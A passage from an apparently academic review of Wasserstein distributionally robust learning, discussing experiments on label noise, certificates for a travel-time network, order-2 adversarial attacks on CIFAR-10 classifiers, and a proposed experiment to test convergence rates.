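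The rise has at least two possible explanations. Wrong labels can act as a regulariser by stopping an overfitted network from becoming very confident. If so, the rise should disappear once ordinary training has a tuned penalty. The data could also differ between corruption levels in some other way, such as separate random draws or a change in the balance of the two classes. Training on the same inputs at every level, and keeping each flipped label flipped at all higher levels, would test this. Until the cause is known, a gap between the two methods at a single corruption level is weak evidence about robustness, because the baseline moves by 4.1 points in an unexpected direction.

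The remaining experiment uses 3,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Robust training is more accurate than ordinary training in most settings, usually by less than 1.3 percentage points, but less accurate in one.

Experiments on these images cannot test the rate. Each image has 784 pixels, so for α = 2 the bound for Lipschitz losses shrinks like n^(−0.0013), and ten times as many images would reduce it by only 0.3%. If the networks learn digits from a few thousand images, they must benefit from structure in the data that Hölder smoothness in 784 dimensions does not describe.

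According to *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning* (Dakhmouche, 2026), Wasserstein robust learning does not improve robustness when the regression function is not convex or Lipschitz. This theoretical result limits how far the gains in the simulations should generalise, but it does not contradict them, because a capped network is Lipschitz by construction. Dakhmouche also proposes a different loss, which performs competitively on physics benchmarks and electric grid data with about a tenth of the computation.

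### Certificates during training

Chu measures how large the gap between worst-case and nominal risk could be for a trained neural network. The data are 1,000 random points in the Madrid road network. The neural network predicts the shortest travel time from each point to the city centre, given the point's two coordinates. It has two layers of 16 units with the tanh activation, which levels out for large inputs, and Chu trains it with the absolute loss.

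Chu tracks three estimates of the gap at a radius of 0.001: the Lipschitz bound, the first-order gradient term, and the adversarial score, which is the layerwise version of the concave certificate. All three rise as the training loss falls. The network becomes steeper as it fits better, which is the tradeoff between approximation error and the radius term in the excess-risk bounds.

The adversarial score is much smaller than the Lipschitz bound and fluctuates less than the gradient term. For radii from 0 to 0.001, the score rises quickly and then flattens as the tanh units saturate, while the gradient term is linear in δ.

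Chu does not compute the true worst-case risk, so the experiment shows that the score is a smaller upper bound than the Lipschitz one but not how close it is to that risk. The distance gives changes in the response a weight of only 0.0001. A radius of 0.001 therefore allows every travel time to move 10 units away from its prediction, which raises the absolute loss of any predictor by 10. Chu's gradient term includes only the slope in the coordinates, so it omits this increase, which is one reason it can fall below the true gap.

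The advantage over the Lipschitz bound should not extend to the ReLU networks of Liu and colleagues, for which the two bounds are equal at small radii.

Chu's other experiment concerns network size. Chu trains convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with a one-step attack on every image, and measures the difference between training and test accuracy over ten runs per radius. The basic network has depth 4 and width 1,024, and the variants change the width, the depth (2, 4 or 6) or the number of pixels (196, 784 or 3,136).

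The difference between training and test accuracy does not grow sharply as the networks get wider or deeper, although a bound based on the number of parameters does. With width W = 1,024 and n = 1,000 images, W/√n is about 32 and doubles when the width doubles, while a difference in accuracy can never exceed 1. This supports complexity measures that do not depend on width, at least for networks of this kind.

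The difference between training and test accuracy is larger for images with fewer pixels, which Chu takes as a sign that the dimension carries no separate penalty. But attacks with the same radius may not be equally strong at different image sizes. If the images are resized copies, one with 3,136 pixels has 16 times as many as one with 196 and about four times the Euclidean length, so a Euclidean perturbation of fixed size is about four times weaker relative to the image. Only the attack that limits the change in each pixel avoids this problem.

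### Attacks that spread their budget

The experiments so far hardly test the order k. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He et al., 2023) compares orders directly on trained image classifiers. The classifiers come from RobustBench, a public collection of attack-resistant models, and are tested on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. The opponent may change the images but not their labels.

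At Wasserstein order 2, unlike at order ∞, the adversary can make smaller changes to images that are easy to misclassify and larger changes to the others. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, with a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Attack | Order | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard benchmark | ∞ | 57.66% | 75.78% |
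| Order-2 attack, cross-entropy loss | 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order-2 attack, DLR loss | 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Order-2 attack, rectified DLR loss | 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Changing the order from ∞ to 2 at the same radius lowers accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The main excess-risk bound of Liu and colleagues has the same radius term at both orders, so it cannot reflect this difference.

Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and the middle rows show that a poor choice of loss can make that bound very loose. The ball of order 2 contains the ball of order ∞, so the true accuracy at order 2 cannot be higher. Yet the attack that maximises the DLR loss, a measure of how clearly the network prefers the correct label, leaves accuracy far above that under AutoAttack. This attack also uses part of its budget on images that the network already misclassifies. The rectified version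 sets the loss of these images to zero, so the attack leaves them unchanged.

Robustness to order-∞ attacks also does not reliably predict robustness to order-2 attacks. Under the order-∞ attack at 8/255, the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial keeps 51.6% accuracy and Engstrom2019Robustness keeps 49.3%. The ranking reverses under the order-2 attack, where Chen2020Adversarial keeps 29.7% and Engstrom2019Robustness keeps 41.9%.

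Bai and colleagues check the strength of their attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a network classifies correctly. An existing method searches for the smallest change to each photograph that fools the network. The root mean square size of these changes is 0.000711, so an order-2 opponent with this radius can fool the network on all 1,000. Their own attack with the same radius fools it on 934, which is close to the best possible.

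The first-order expansion also gives an estimate of accuracy under attack without running one. For 100 images this takes between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate is reliable for small radii. At a radius of 8/255 it fails for some networks, where the intended lower bound on accuracy is higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack.

These results concern networks that others trained, mostly against order-∞ attacks. Bai and colleagues describe two ways to train against order-2 attacks but do not try them, so they do not measure the excess risk of a Wasserstein robust estimator.

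### An experiment on the rate

None of these experiments varies the sample size n, the cap K and the radius δ together. A test of the rate would need to vary all three, which would be feasible with low-dimensional data. For example, with two inputs, a target of smoothness 2, the absolute loss and constants set to 1, the Lipschitz theorem gives a cap that rises from 8 to 63 as n grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and a depth of at least 6.

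The first plot would show the excess worst-case risk against n on logarithmic axes, at a radius below n^(−1/2). The theorem predicts a slope of at most −0.2, up to logarithms, so the excess should fall at least fourfold over the whole range of n. If the slope were close to −0.5, the excess would fall by a factor of 32 and the bound would be loose. Only a curve that stayed flatter than −0.2 at large n would cast doubt on the theorem, and the training algorithm could also be the cause of that.

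The radius term needs its own plot, with n fixed, δ on the horizontal axis and one curve for each of the caps K = 8, 16 and 32. If the excess risk grows like δK, each curve will rise in proportion to δ, and doubling K will double the excess. At δ = 0.02, the term δK would be 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. The bounds through the dual variable predict nearly flat curves on a bounded data space, so the plot would show which kind of bound better matches the measured excess risk.

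Measuring the worst-case risk is feasible with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a response between −1 and 1, because a grid of spacing 0.05 has only 18,081 points. For each data point, a computer can search the whole grid for the position with the highest loss minus transport penalty, where γ is the weight on the penalty. Any value of γ gives an upper limit on the worst-case risk, up to an error from the grid spacing, and an explicit attack gives a lower limit.

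Computing the excess risk also requires the smallest attainable worst-case risk, which is unknown for most targets. One can approximate it by training on a much larger sample. For a zero target with median-zero noise, it is exactly the mean absolute noise plus δ if the opponent may move responses without limit. The zero function attains this value because no function has a smaller nominal risk or a smaller gap between worst-case and nominal risk.

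Each plot should include ordinary training over the same networks, with and without a tuned penalty. With four sample sizes, three caps, five radii and 20 repetitions, the robust method alone takes 1,200 training runs.
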